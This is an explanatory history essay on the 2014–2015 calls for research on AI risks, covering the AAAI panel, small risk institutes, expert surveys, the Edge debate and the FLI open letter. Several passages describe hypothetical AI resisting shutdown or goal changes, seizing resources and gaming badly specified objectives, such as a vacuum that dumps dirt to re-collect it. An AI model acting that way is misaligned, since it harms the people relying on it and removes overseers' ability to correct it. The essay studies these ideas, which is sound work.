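# Early calls for research on AI's risks and benefits, and what followed

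## What the early calls asked for, and who was doing the work before 2014

In 2014 and 2015, a group of scientists, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, argued that hardly anyone was doing serious research on how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might help or harm humanity. They asked for money and people to study both. An open letter followed, then a grants competition, and over the next decade a research field developed with its own funders and institutes. How much credit the scientists deserve for that field depends partly on what research existed before their calls and on what exactly they asked for.

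### Capability, safety and benefit

Most AI research is capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) wrote *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* to accompany the 2015 open letter. They described the field as having worked until then largely on techniques that are neutral about purpose. They wanted researchers to work alongside this on "robust and beneficial" AI, meaning systems that reliably do what we want and that serve society.

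One example from Russell and colleagues is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own dirt container. It scores highest by dumping the dirt on the floor, cleaning it up and dumping it again, indefinitely. A capability researcher might ask how to make the robot pick up dirt faster, but a good answer would only speed up the loop. The other kind of researcher asks how to state the goal so that a machine that pursues it well leaves a clean floor. The repair is easy here (scoring the cleanliness of the floor instead of the quantity of dirt collected), but Russell and colleagues noted that writing a correct specification is often harder than writing correct code.

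One example question from economics is when, and in what order, machines will take over various jobs, and how that will affect the wages of less skilled workers. The paper's legal example is self-driving cars. If they halved the roughly 40,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, car makers might face 20,000 lawsuits from the families of people who died in their cars and get no thanks for the lives saved, because the survivors would not know whom to thank. The legal question is which liability rules would let society keep this reduction in deaths.

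These questions are worth asking even without superintelligent machines, although the term "AI safety" often makes people think of superintelligence alone. AI safety research is work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or loss of control. Alignment is a narrower term for getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. The vacuum cleaner is a failure of alignment. Software that a fraudster uses to imitate a victim's relative is aligned, because it does what the fraudster intends, but the harm is still a matter for AI safety. The question about wages falls mostly outside both terms, since wages can fall even when every machine works as intended. The scientists of 2015 wanted research on all of these problems.

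Safety and capability are hard to separate in practice. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that was then deciding which causes to support, asked two scientific advisers for promising research areas. They were Dario Amodei, then at the Chinese company Baidu's laboratory in Silicon Valley, and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford. Their suggestions, which appear in Open Philanthropy's 2015 write-up *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, included systems that can tell when they are likely to be wrong, systems whose decisions people can understand, and systems that keep working when conditions change. Any of these might reduce the risk of an accident, but a company with no interest in risk might also pay for them to improve its products.

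Funders such as Open Philanthropy also consider neglectedness, which is how little money and effort a problem receives relative to what it could use. An extra researcher is expected to add more where few are working. But a problem may be neglected because nobody knows how to start on it, so neglectedness has to be considered together with tractability, which is how much extra work can be expected to help. The case for new funding in 2015 relied heavily on neglectedness, and therefore on a count of who was already working on the problem.

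### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Leading AI researchers had considered the long-term risks of their field some years earlier and were fairly calm about them. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists twenty-five members, including the two chairs and other well-known researchers such as Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun.

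Public alarm was part of the motive. Writers such as Ray Kurzweil promised a technological "singularity", a moment when machine intelligence would transform everything, and films showed robots out of control. Horvitz told a New York Times reporter in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement".

After months of discussion by email and phone, the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The chairs chose it partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on rules for recombinant DNA, then a new technique for splicing genes. Horvitz and Selman were careful not to overstate the comparison. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments and had a fast-moving technique to contain, whereas AI researchers openly called the pace of their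 field somewhat disappointing.

The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarised the work of three subgroups. The first considered the pace of AI, popular concerns about it and the control of intelligent machines. The second considered shorter-term problems, such as privacy, the handover of control between people and machines, and criminals who might create malware that learns about its victims. The third considered ethics and law, including who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly and unforeseen mistake, and how living with machines that feign emotion affects people.

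The first subgroup discussed the "intelligence explosion", which the mathematician I. J. Good had proposed in 1965. His idea was that once computers could design computers more intelligent than themselves, each generation would build a better one, and humans would soon fall far behind. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about this prospect, a coming singularity, and any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems.

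The scepticism was not unanimous. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes the blogger's conversation with David McAllester, who chaired the first subgroup. The post defines the singularity as the event where computers out-think humans. McAllester would not commit to a date, but he thought it could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. That is a weaker claim than an intelligence explosion, since machines could overtake people slowly, but it suggests he did not dismiss the whole subject as science fiction.

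The panel still recommended more research. Its members agreed on the value of better methods for understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computer systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" properly and distinguish its possible variants, so that people could estimate how likely or dangerous each one was. In the same passage, the subgroup suggested outreach to tell people how unlikely the radical outcomes were. These suggestions were in tension, because it was early to reassure the public about an intelligence explosion if researchers still had to define it before they could estimate its likelihood.

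The interim report contains no budget or grant programme, and little in it would have pushed a funder to act. Selman later wrote in *Intelligence Explosion*, an undated set of slides, that members felt the field needed careful study but saw no great urgency, and that they found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. Five years on, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. He attributed this mainly to progress in machine perception, which had at last begun to work. For decades researchers had built planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that other systems would supply the seeing and hearing, and now such systems existed. He still saw no consensus on what to do.

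In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) described a programme that grew out of the panel. He proposed it to Stanford University in early 2014, and the university accepted it that June. A standing committee would recruit a new study panel every five years, for a century, to assess AI's effects on people and society. Loss of control was one of many topics on his list, along with democracy, warfare, economics and the psychology of living with machines. Horvitz gave at least as much weight to unrealised benefits. He argued that useful methods for healthcare already existed but hospitals were not using them, and that people were dying because of the delay. He expected such missed opportunities to keep outweighing the worries others had voiced.

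### Four small institutes

By 2014 a few small organisations outside mainstream AI research were working on the risks of advanced AI. The oldest of the four described here was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to speed up AI development. He came to think that a machine more intelligent than people could endanger them, and the institute turned to that problem. It took its present name in 2013.

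MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) has the most exact figures for any of the four. The institute raised $1,237,557 in contributions in 2014. It began that year with one full-time technical researcher and had four by March 2015. Its staff released fourteen technical papers and reports, counting a sequence of blog posts. Most of this work was mathematics and logic. One recurring problem was how a system that rewrites itself can trust its successor, when a formal system cannot straightforwardly prove the reliability of another as powerful as itself. MIRI also supported fourteen local study groups around the world, and about 85 people had attended at least one of its workshops. MIRI said that at the start of 2014 it had identified several open problems but had very few researchers available to work on them.

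The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, mainly with a donation from the entrepreneur James Martin, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. According to *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014), FHI had spent about £700,000 (a little over $1 million) in the previous year and employed nine researchers, two project managers and an administrator. A typical researcher produced about four papers a year as sole or main author. Ó hÉigeartaigh managed the institute, and Nick Beckstead, who took the notes, also worked there and warned readers of his possible bias.

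Not all of that was research on AI. FHI staff also worked on population ethics, global health policy, human enhancement and, with the insurer Amlin, the risks of relying on financial models. More than 80 percent of FHI's money came from industry and academic funders through two large projects, and most of the researchers had to work within the terms of those grants. Ó hÉigeartaigh named only two people, Bostrom and Daniel Dewey, who could spend almost all their time on what they thought most important. Both large projects were due to end by April 2016, with no guaranteed grant income after that. The institute's main product of those years was Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that a very capable machine with a badly chosen goal could cause human extinction.

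The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge did not yet have a research programme. Its three eminent founders, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, all had other full-time commitments. Tallinn had provided £60,000 in seed money, and an application for a large European Research Council grant had narrowly failed. A donor had promised £50,000 a year for three years, and CSER was looking for another £20,000 a year to hire one postdoctoral researcher. Meanwhile, its founders and advisers held workshops, gave public lectures and talked to policymakers.

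The Future of Life Institute (FLI), based in Boston and led by Tegmark, was even newer. It described itself as volunteer-run, and Open Philanthropy could not find a budget figure for it or for CSER. In 2014 it mattered for its outreach and its connections.

MIRI, FHI, CSER and FLI had many people in common. Tallinn helped to fund MIRI, paid for CSER's start and co-founded both CSER and FLI. FHI's people advised the two new institutes, and Ó hÉigeartaigh credited FHI's efforts with drawing Stuart Russell into the subject. Dewey, who wrote the research-priorities document with Russell and Tegmark, held a fellowship at FHI. Because largely the same circle of people was behind them, the four institutes were closer to one sign of growing interest than to four. Two of them had about $1 million a year each.

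Open Philanthropy observed that MIRI and FHI had focused on loss of control, and that deliberate misuse of advanced AI, for example by governments or armed groups, had received less analysis although it might matter as much. Amodei thought such misuse might be among the most serious and least studied risks.

### The same problems under other names

Counting only four researchers in Berkeley and part of an institute in Oxford leaves out everyone who was working on similar problems without calling them AI safety. Russell and colleagues cited many of those people.

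Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Computer scientists had used it to produce seL4, a complete operating-system kernel (the core program that runs a computer's hardware) with a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. DARPA, the American military's research agency, was funding similar high-assurance tools under a programme called HACMS. Security researchers were building systems to detect intruders and analyse malware. Control theorists were trying to verify robots, and a few people had begun trying to verify neural networks, the learning systems behind most recent progress in AI.

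Machine ethics was also an active field. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, described the Asilomar meeting on a blog about artificial moral agents, a subject on which they had already published a book. They argued that if a machine cannot apply a moral standard fast enough to guide it in an emergency, its designers will have to settle for an approximation that takes less computation. In Britain, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, had its own principles for robotics. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee had examined policies for an automated economy, and the legal scholar Ryan Calo had proposed a Federal Robotics Commission for the United States.

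The seL4 proof shows why it is hard to say how much of this work should count. The proof holds because the designers knew exactly what machine the software would run on. A robot's designers know its surroundings only in part, and a learning system keeps changing after its designers have finished with it. Russell and colleagues judged that much remained to be done before anyone could be confident that such a system would learn to meet its design criteria in realistic settings. A proof also takes the specification as given, so the vacuum cleaner could run fully verified code and still dump its dirt to clean it up again. But Russell and colleagues also expected verified low-level software to remove whole classes of faults from advanced AI systems too, so this work deserves some weight.

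"Little research" is hard to defend as a description of work in economics, law, security and verification in 2014, even if much of that work had yet to deal with AI in particular. It is about right for the control of systems more capable than people. In 2015, Open Philanthropy made a narrower claim that is easier to support: these problems were getting very little attention from dedicated researchers, and very little of that attention came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning. The lack of machine-learning expertise is more telling, since MIRI's staff mostly did logic, FHI was part of a philosophy faculty, and the people building learning systems were, with few exceptions, working on something else.

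## The 2014 article that said too little was being studied

In April 2014 the Huffington Post published an opinion piece by four scientists, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. CSER gave its title as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*. On 1 May The Independent, a British newspaper, ran a slightly different version under a headline that began with the name of Hawking, the most famous of the four. Hawking was a theoretical physicist at Cambridge. Tegmark and Wilczek were physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Wilczek had won a Nobel Prize. Only Russell, co-author of a leading textbook on AI, worked in the field.

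While the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, the four warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake people had ever made. They cited self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and phone assistants such as Siri, and expected all of these to look minor compared with what the coming decades would bring.

The four began with the benefits. They wrote that everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, so nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI magnifies it, though ending war, disease and poverty would be high on anyone's list. They then described the dangers, starting with the most immediate. Armies were already considering weapons that choose their own targets. Later, AI might bring both great wealth and great economic dislocation. Further ahead, an intelligence explosion of the kind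 I. J. Good had proposed might produce machines that could outwit financial markets and human leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can.

To show how badly the world was preparing for AI, the four imagined a superior alien civilisation sending a message that it would arrive in a few decades. They thought nobody would just tell the aliens to call when they got here and that the lights would be on, but that people were treating AI more or less this way. They wrote that "little serious research is devoted to these issues outside non-profit institutes", and named CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI. The Huffington Post text had "small non-profit institutes", which the Future of Humanity Institute quoted on its website. The article ended by urging everyone, "not only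 scientists, industrialists and generals", to ask what they could do now. That quotation is from the Huffington Post text, as copied by the blogger Wei in *We should take Skynet seriously*.

Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on CSER's advisory board (Moss, 2014), and Tegmark also led FLI. The Independent's author notes listed their university posts and books but not these ties. So three of the people who said too little research was being done had links to institutes that stood to gain if funders responded. That is a reason to check the claim, though not evidence against it.

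The claim is about right for loss of control. But "these issues" also included weapons and jobs, and the four cited existing work on both, including the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons and a book by Brynjolfsson and McAfee. They gave no figure for how much research there was or should be, and did not ask any particular funder for money. Moss fairly described the article as a call for more research, though it left much of the case for that research unstated.

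### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the argument needs something like these premises:

1. Very capable AI could do people enormous good or enormous harm.
2. The chance that someone will build it within decades is not negligible.
3. Research on how to get the good and avoid the harm takes years, so it has to start well before the machines exist.
4. Hardly anyone is doing this research.
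5. Useful research is possible now.

If all five are true, there is a strong case for more people to start work soon.

AI's potential benefits need little defence. Bostrom made the fullest case for the potential harm later in 2014, in *Superintelligence*. He defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms people in nearly every field that interests them. Bostrom argued for what he called the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and goals are independent, so a machine could be extremely good at reaching goals while having almost any goal. He also argued that some intermediate aims help with nearly every final goal. A machine is more likely to reach its goal if it gains resources, becomes more capable, and avoids being switched off or given a different goal. A machine with a harmless-sounding goal could therefore have reason to take resources that people need to live.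 If its abilities rose quickly from human level to far above it, people might have no chance to correct the mistake.

Open Philanthropy repeated two of Bostrom's deliberately simplified examples. In one, a machine has to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and converts the solar system, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware. In the other, a machine that runs a paperclip factory turns the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. Both machines pursue exactly the goals their designers gave them, but those goals are flawed.

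Open Philanthropy called this argument highly speculative but thought the scenarios plausible enough to prepare for. It reasoned partly from evolution. Humans had little time, in evolutionary terms, to become more intelligent than their ancestors, so the gain may have been small on some absolute scale. Yet that gain seems to have turned a mammal with a limited effect on its surroundings into a species whose decisions affect the fate of many others. Open Philanthropy also thought people would lose control only if a machine could reason across a very wide range of subjects and acted as an agent, comparing possible actions by their expected consequences and choosing the one that scored best. A narrower system, such as one that only read scientific papers and proposed experiments, could transform the world before any such agent existed.

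The best-known evidence on the chance of very capable AI was a survey that Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported the full results. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and avoided the phrase "human-level" because it annoyed people. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of such intelligence, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They also divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity if it did come to exist, from extremely good to extremely bad (an existential catastrophe).

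| Group | Replies | 50% chance by (median) | 90% chance by (median) | Bad or extremely bad (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
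| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

Respondents were hopeful overall. On average, they put the probability of a good or extremely good outcome at 52 percent, and the most-cited authors put it at 60 percent.

The sample was poor. Of the 170 replies, 115 came from people who had attended conferences Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. Of those, 72 came from meetings on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a label used mainly by researchers already trying to build machines with general abilities. Both the AGI attendees and the other conference attendees gave much higher odds of a bad outcome than the Greek researchers or the most-cited authors. People who thought the question was confused may have stayed away. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered and got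 three more replies, too few to draw conclusions from. They also excluded anyone who ticked "never" from the averages, and 28 people did so for the 90 percent question.

An different group of people gave very different answers. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, attended by many prominent AI researchers, the organisers asked when, at the earliest, machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished votes. Of 123 people, 41 percent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent "never". The question set a higher standard for machines, since it asked about every aspect of intelligence rather than most professions, but the wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

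Müller and Bostrom wanted readers to take their results "with some grains of salt" and said their aim was to gauge opinion, not to make well-founded predictions. This hardly matters for the 2014 argument, which holds as long as the chance is not negligible. The most-cited authors they surveyed gave even odds of such machines by 2050 and, if the machines arrived, an 8 percent chance of existential catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives, very crudely, 4 percent. Even if that is cut tenfold because few replied and nobody can forecast such things, it is still one chance in 250, and most people would not accept that risk of collapse in a bridge. Forecasts still disagree widely in 2026. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* that its median expert put AGI at 2050, on a stricter definition and assuming it arrives before 2100.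 In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the "first general AI system" at October 2032.

The claim that the research takes years had less evidence behind it. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) said the problem needed "several decades of careful preparation" and was harder than managing climate change. Nobody could have known this in 2014, when hardly anyone had tried to solve it. It is safer to claim only that a new researcher needs several years of training before producing anything, and a new field needs longer, so waiting for clear signs of danger could leave too little time. The alien message makes this vivid, but it also makes the case look stronger than it was, because the aliens say when they will arrive and there is no known date for AI.

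The message also leaves out what anyone should do with the decades of warning. The rest of the article leaves this out too, and the four gave no example of a research question. Müller and Bostrom left the same gap when they went straight from their forecasts to the conclusion that research should begin "before it is too late". A survey about dates and dangers cannot show that research done now would help. As the argument stood in the spring of 2014, the weakest of its five premises was that useful work was already possible. Both the value of new money and the best objection from AI researchers depend on that premise.

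### What an extra dollar does in a small field

MIRI argued that thousands of researchers and policymakers were already working on climate change and only a handful on the safety of advanced AI, so at the margin talented people should move from climate change to AI safety. This argument relies on AI safety being more neglected and does not require AI to be the greater danger.

The reasoning assumes diminishing returns, meaning that the first research in a field achieves more than later research at the same cost. One simple way to express this is to let benefit grow with the logarithm of spending:

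*B* = *k* × ln(*S*)

Here *S* is what the field spends in a year, and *k* stands for the importance and tractability of the problem. The benefit of one more dollar is the slope of this curve, *k*/*S*. If *k* is the same for both, an added dollar does 100 times as much good in a field that spends $2 million a year, roughly what MIRI and FHI spent between them, as in one that spends $200 million.

The small field's advantage shrinks as the gift grows, because the gift makes the field less neglected. Adding $1 million raises ln(*S*) by about 0.405 in the small field and about 0.005 in the large one, so the gift does about 81 times as much good in the small field. With $10 million, the ratio falls to about 37. Also, *k* is rarely the same for two problems. If the larger field's problem is a hundred times as important, or a hundred times as easy to make progress on through research, an extra dollar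 does the same amount of good in either field.

The formula fails when funding is near zero, since it implies that the first dollar in an empty field is almost infinitely valuable. A donor in 1900 who wanted to make nuclear reactors safe would have achieved nothing, however neglected the subject was, because nobody had discovered fission and so nobody could have asked a useful question about reactors. In such a field, the curve is flat at first and rises only once someone finds a useful question to study. A donor can cheaply pay a few people to look for one, but has no reason to spend as if the questions already existed.

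A shortage of people has a similar effect. If a field has good questions but only ten people able to work on them, and each can use $200,000 a year, the field can absorb $2 million a year. Any further money that year would raise salaries, sit in a bank account or go to someone who can't do the work well. Its benefit would be close to zero, even though the formula predicted a hundredfold advantage. This was a constraint in 2014, when MIRI had open problems but almost nobody to work on them. In that case, a donor does best to pay for training and for meetings that draw in people from neighbouring fields. The benefit then comes some years later, which is another reason to start early.

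MIRI's claim that AI safety is an exceptionally hard problem therefore has mixed implications for a funder. A hard problem takes longer, so work on it should begin sooner. MIRI used difficulty only as an argument for more effort, but difficulty also lowers *k*, and so the expected benefit of each dollar.

### Whether machines would seek power

In November 2014 Edge, a website that publishes conversations among scientists, hosted a debate about the warnings. The debate opened with a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, and Edge invited comments from others, including Russell. Open Philanthropy later judged the arguments in this debate to be broadly representative of those it had seen against taking the risk seriously, and did not find them convincing.

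In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) objected to the story that AI techniques were leading to a new kind of being, a story he compared to a religion. He did not object to the techniques themselves, some of which he had helped to develop. He thought the story led to promises that engineers could not keep, followed by collapses in funding, and made people defer to recommendation software without any way to check whether the recommendations were good. In his view, it also hid the work of millions of human translators, whose translations supplied the examples for translation software and who got no pay for them.

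Lanier illustrated his argument about danger with small drones that can kill. In one case, teenagers or terrorists make them in large numbers, and in the other an AI system does. Lanier thought the difference hardly mattered, because the drones do the killing and society has to stop them from spreading either way. He was right that limiting such drones would be useful in both cases, but how well any limit works depends partly on who or what directs them. Police can arrest teenagers, and teenagers may lose interest, whereas a system that plans better than the police could look for a way around each new barrier. MIRI replied that focusing only on the physical device was like saying that humans rule the planet because of their bodies rather than their intelligence.

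The psychologist Steven Pinker made the objection that others have repeated most often. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that a machine can have it without having any particular goal. In his view, people who imagine robots seizing power are projecting a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto them. He attributed the existence of despots to the way natural selection shaped humans, and argued that no similar process has shaped computers.

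MIRI agreed with nearly all of this, since the separation of intelligence from goals is Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, but drew a different conclusion. A machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would not be trying to rule anyone. But it could calculate more digits with more hardware, and could keep going longer if nobody could stop it. The writer Kevin Kelly had asked what a program would gain by making itself unalterable. MIRI answered that a machine is more likely to reach its present goal if nobody replaces that goal.

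Russell made the point less dramatically and more mathematically in a reply that the Future of Humanity Institute quoted at length. If a system controls many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

Suppose, for example, that a machine divides ten units of water a day between a factory and a river. Its only objective is the factory's output, which rises with every unit the factory gets. The best plan for that objective gives the factory all ten units, and the river dries up. A weak planner that tries only small changes from an even split would do little damage, but a better planner with the same objective would find the plan that dries up the river. This is why Russell saw the danger in the ability to make high-quality decisions, and not in "spooky emergent consciousness".

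The example answers Pinker because it doesn't depend on ambition or malice. It does depend on the instruction to maximise. If the designers had told the machine to send the factory six units and stop, four would have reached the river. MIRI knew of the objection that a goal need not be a maximising one, and referred readers to Bostrom's book for a reply. So the disagreement is about what kind of system people will build, and in 2014 neither side had much evidence about that. The computer scientist Joscha Bach, one of many contributors excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, expected machines to take on, at least at first, the motives of the organisations and people that used them, which would mean that the trouble would start with the users.

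Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the textbook, doubted that intelligence confers so much power. He had spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and he was fairly sure that a mind a thousand times faster would not have found one either. This is a good argument against the idea that a clever enough machine could do anything. It is less reassuring about whether machines could defeat people, since humans overwhelmed other species without solving every problem they faced.

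In 2023, Lanier was still arguing that people had nothing to fear from AI, on the television programme presented in Semafor's *Bottom Line* (2023). The linguist Emily Bender has since made a related objection in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), denying that the term refers to any coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to come. Her objection would be a problem for a warning about "AI" in general, but it has less force against Russell's argument, which applies to any system that optimises an incomplete objective, whatever people call it.

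### Whether it was too early

Pinker also argued, in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), that progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow", so engineers would have plenty of time to learn from each version and add safeguards as they went. The answers to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave him some support. Asked how soon machines would go from matching people in most professions to greatly surpassing them, respondents gave a median chance of 10 percent within two years and 75 percent within thirty. The most-cited authors gave medians of 5 and 50 percent. Most respondents seem not to have expected a sudden leap, but even a 5 percent chance of one is a reason not to leave safeguards until later.

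Andrew Ng, a member of the AAAI panel of 2008–09 and by then chief scientist of Baidu, gave the objection its most famous form. In a February 2015 interview, which appears in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he compared working to prevent evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation might be a serious problem there in hundreds of years, once people have colonised the planet, but he saw no productive way to work on it yet. Ng also had a technical reason for thinking such machines were far off. Translation software had already processed more English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet it still translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of that. He inferred that people must learn very differently from machines.

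He kept using the comparison for years. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that he told a conference that year he was more concerned about jobs. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) quoted him as seeing no clear path to sentient machines, and said they might take hundreds or thousands of years. But Russell's concern didn't depend on sentience, because a machine like his water-dividing one could do harm without having feelings.

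Ng's objection combines a claim about dates with a claim about whether anyone could do useful work. His dates were far outside the range his most-cited colleagues had given in a survey, though the survey was weak. The people he was arguing against were also less hurried than he implied. MIRI wrote that it and Bostrom thought later dates more likely than those colleagues did, and that it wanted work to begin because the problem was hard, not because the machines were close.

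Russell distrusted confident claims that advanced AI was centuries away. He recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and that the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is only one example, and Szilard did not demonstrate the reaction in uranium until 1939. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) quotes Russell as asking for "just a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of disaster, rather than proof that it was coming. That standard is too low for deciding what to fund, because countless imaginable dangers would meet it. A funder would still need to know which of them it could do something about.

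Overpopulation on Mars is also a poor comparison for the problem of controlling AI. Overpopulation builds up slowly and visibly, so colonists could respond as it grew. Russell worried that a highly capable decision-maker connected to the internet could have an irreversible effect on humanity. If he was right, people could not count on learning from the first serious failure.

Ng's claim that nobody could yet work on the problem is harder to dismiss, because the four scientists had not shown otherwise. Some of his fellow researchers had begun to show that people could. In another of the Edge essays that MIRI excerpted, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich divided an intelligence explosion into four steps. A system would have to run experiments, discover new simplifying structures, use them to design new computing methods, and then give those designs the autonomy and resources to repeat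 the process. He knew of no system that had done all four, and he thought only the last step was dangerous. He advised limiting the resources that an automated designer can pass on to its designs, much as engineers already limit resources when they test new devices. He thought this would be easy in practice and was not persuaded that a devious machine would talk people out of it. Researchers can use ordinary software to investigate whether he was right.

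Russell thought regulating basic research would be infeasible and misdirected, and said nobody in AI was calling for it. He wanted the whole field to stop pursuing pure intelligence and instead build intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. Researchers should regard this work as part of AI itself, he thought, just as containment is part of nuclear fusion research. He argued that they would have to solve the problem anyway, even for relatively unintelligent systems that work among people. The dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner is far from superintelligent, and anyone with a simulator could have studied what was wrong with its goal in 2014.

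## The 2015 open letter and its list of research priorities

The 2014 article gave no examples of useful research questions. In January 2015, FLI published an open letter with a twelve-page list of such questions attached. The letter came out of a conference in Puerto Rico, and many of the world's best-known AI researchers signed it.

### The Puerto Rico conference

The conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 at a hotel in San Juan. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) put attendance at roughly 70, while Conn's review of the year for FLI, *2015* (2015), put it at about 80. Tallinn, FLI and CSER provided the money and organisational help.

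The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee of eleven. Four of them worked for Google: Peter Norvig and the three founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. The committee also included Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel, and Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on AI. Nobody from MIRI or FHI was on the committee, although several of their researchers attended the conference.

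The organisers wanted mainstream AI researchers because, as Conn acknowledged, few of them had been thinking about safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the technical problems needed the best minds in computer science, and that recent progress in speech and image recognition had made effects on society that once seemed distant look close. He still thought human-level AI was at least decades away, and wanted researchers to use that time. FLI co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna told Popular Science that the institute also wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build beneficial machines.

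FLI invited no reporters, and nobody could share a participant's remarks without permission. There was one session each on the economy, human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics, with long afternoon breaks for discussion on the beach. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky and Shane Legg of DeepMind were on its panel. McMillan (2015), in *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds*, thought it remarkable that someone as famous as Musk would address a conference on AI ethics, and described the subject as long the domain of obscure academics.

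The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of conference participants' biographies, also includes Howie Lempel, who was investigating global catastrophic risks for Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had paused most of its work on AI when it learned of the upcoming conference.

### What the letter asked for

The letter is four paragraphs long, and most of it describes progress. It repeats, almost word for word, the 2014 article's sentence about civilisation as a product of human intelligence, but omits the article's aliens, outwitted leaders and "worst mistake". It refers to danger only when it recommends reaping AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

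In one sentence, the signatories recommended "expanded research" to make increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial, and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not call for a pause or slowdown, propose regulation, name a sum of money or address a particular government or funder. They closed by saying that "there are concrete research directions that can be pursued today", which answered the objection that it was too early to start.

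Essentially everyone at the conference had signed the letter by the end, according to Conn. Russell and colleagues' list of prominent signatories includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three researchers most closely associated with deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 and began to warn that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun dismissed such warnings. The list also includes Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, Jen-Hsun Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, and Norvig, who had doubted on Edge that intelligence confers so much power, but it does not include Andrew Ng.

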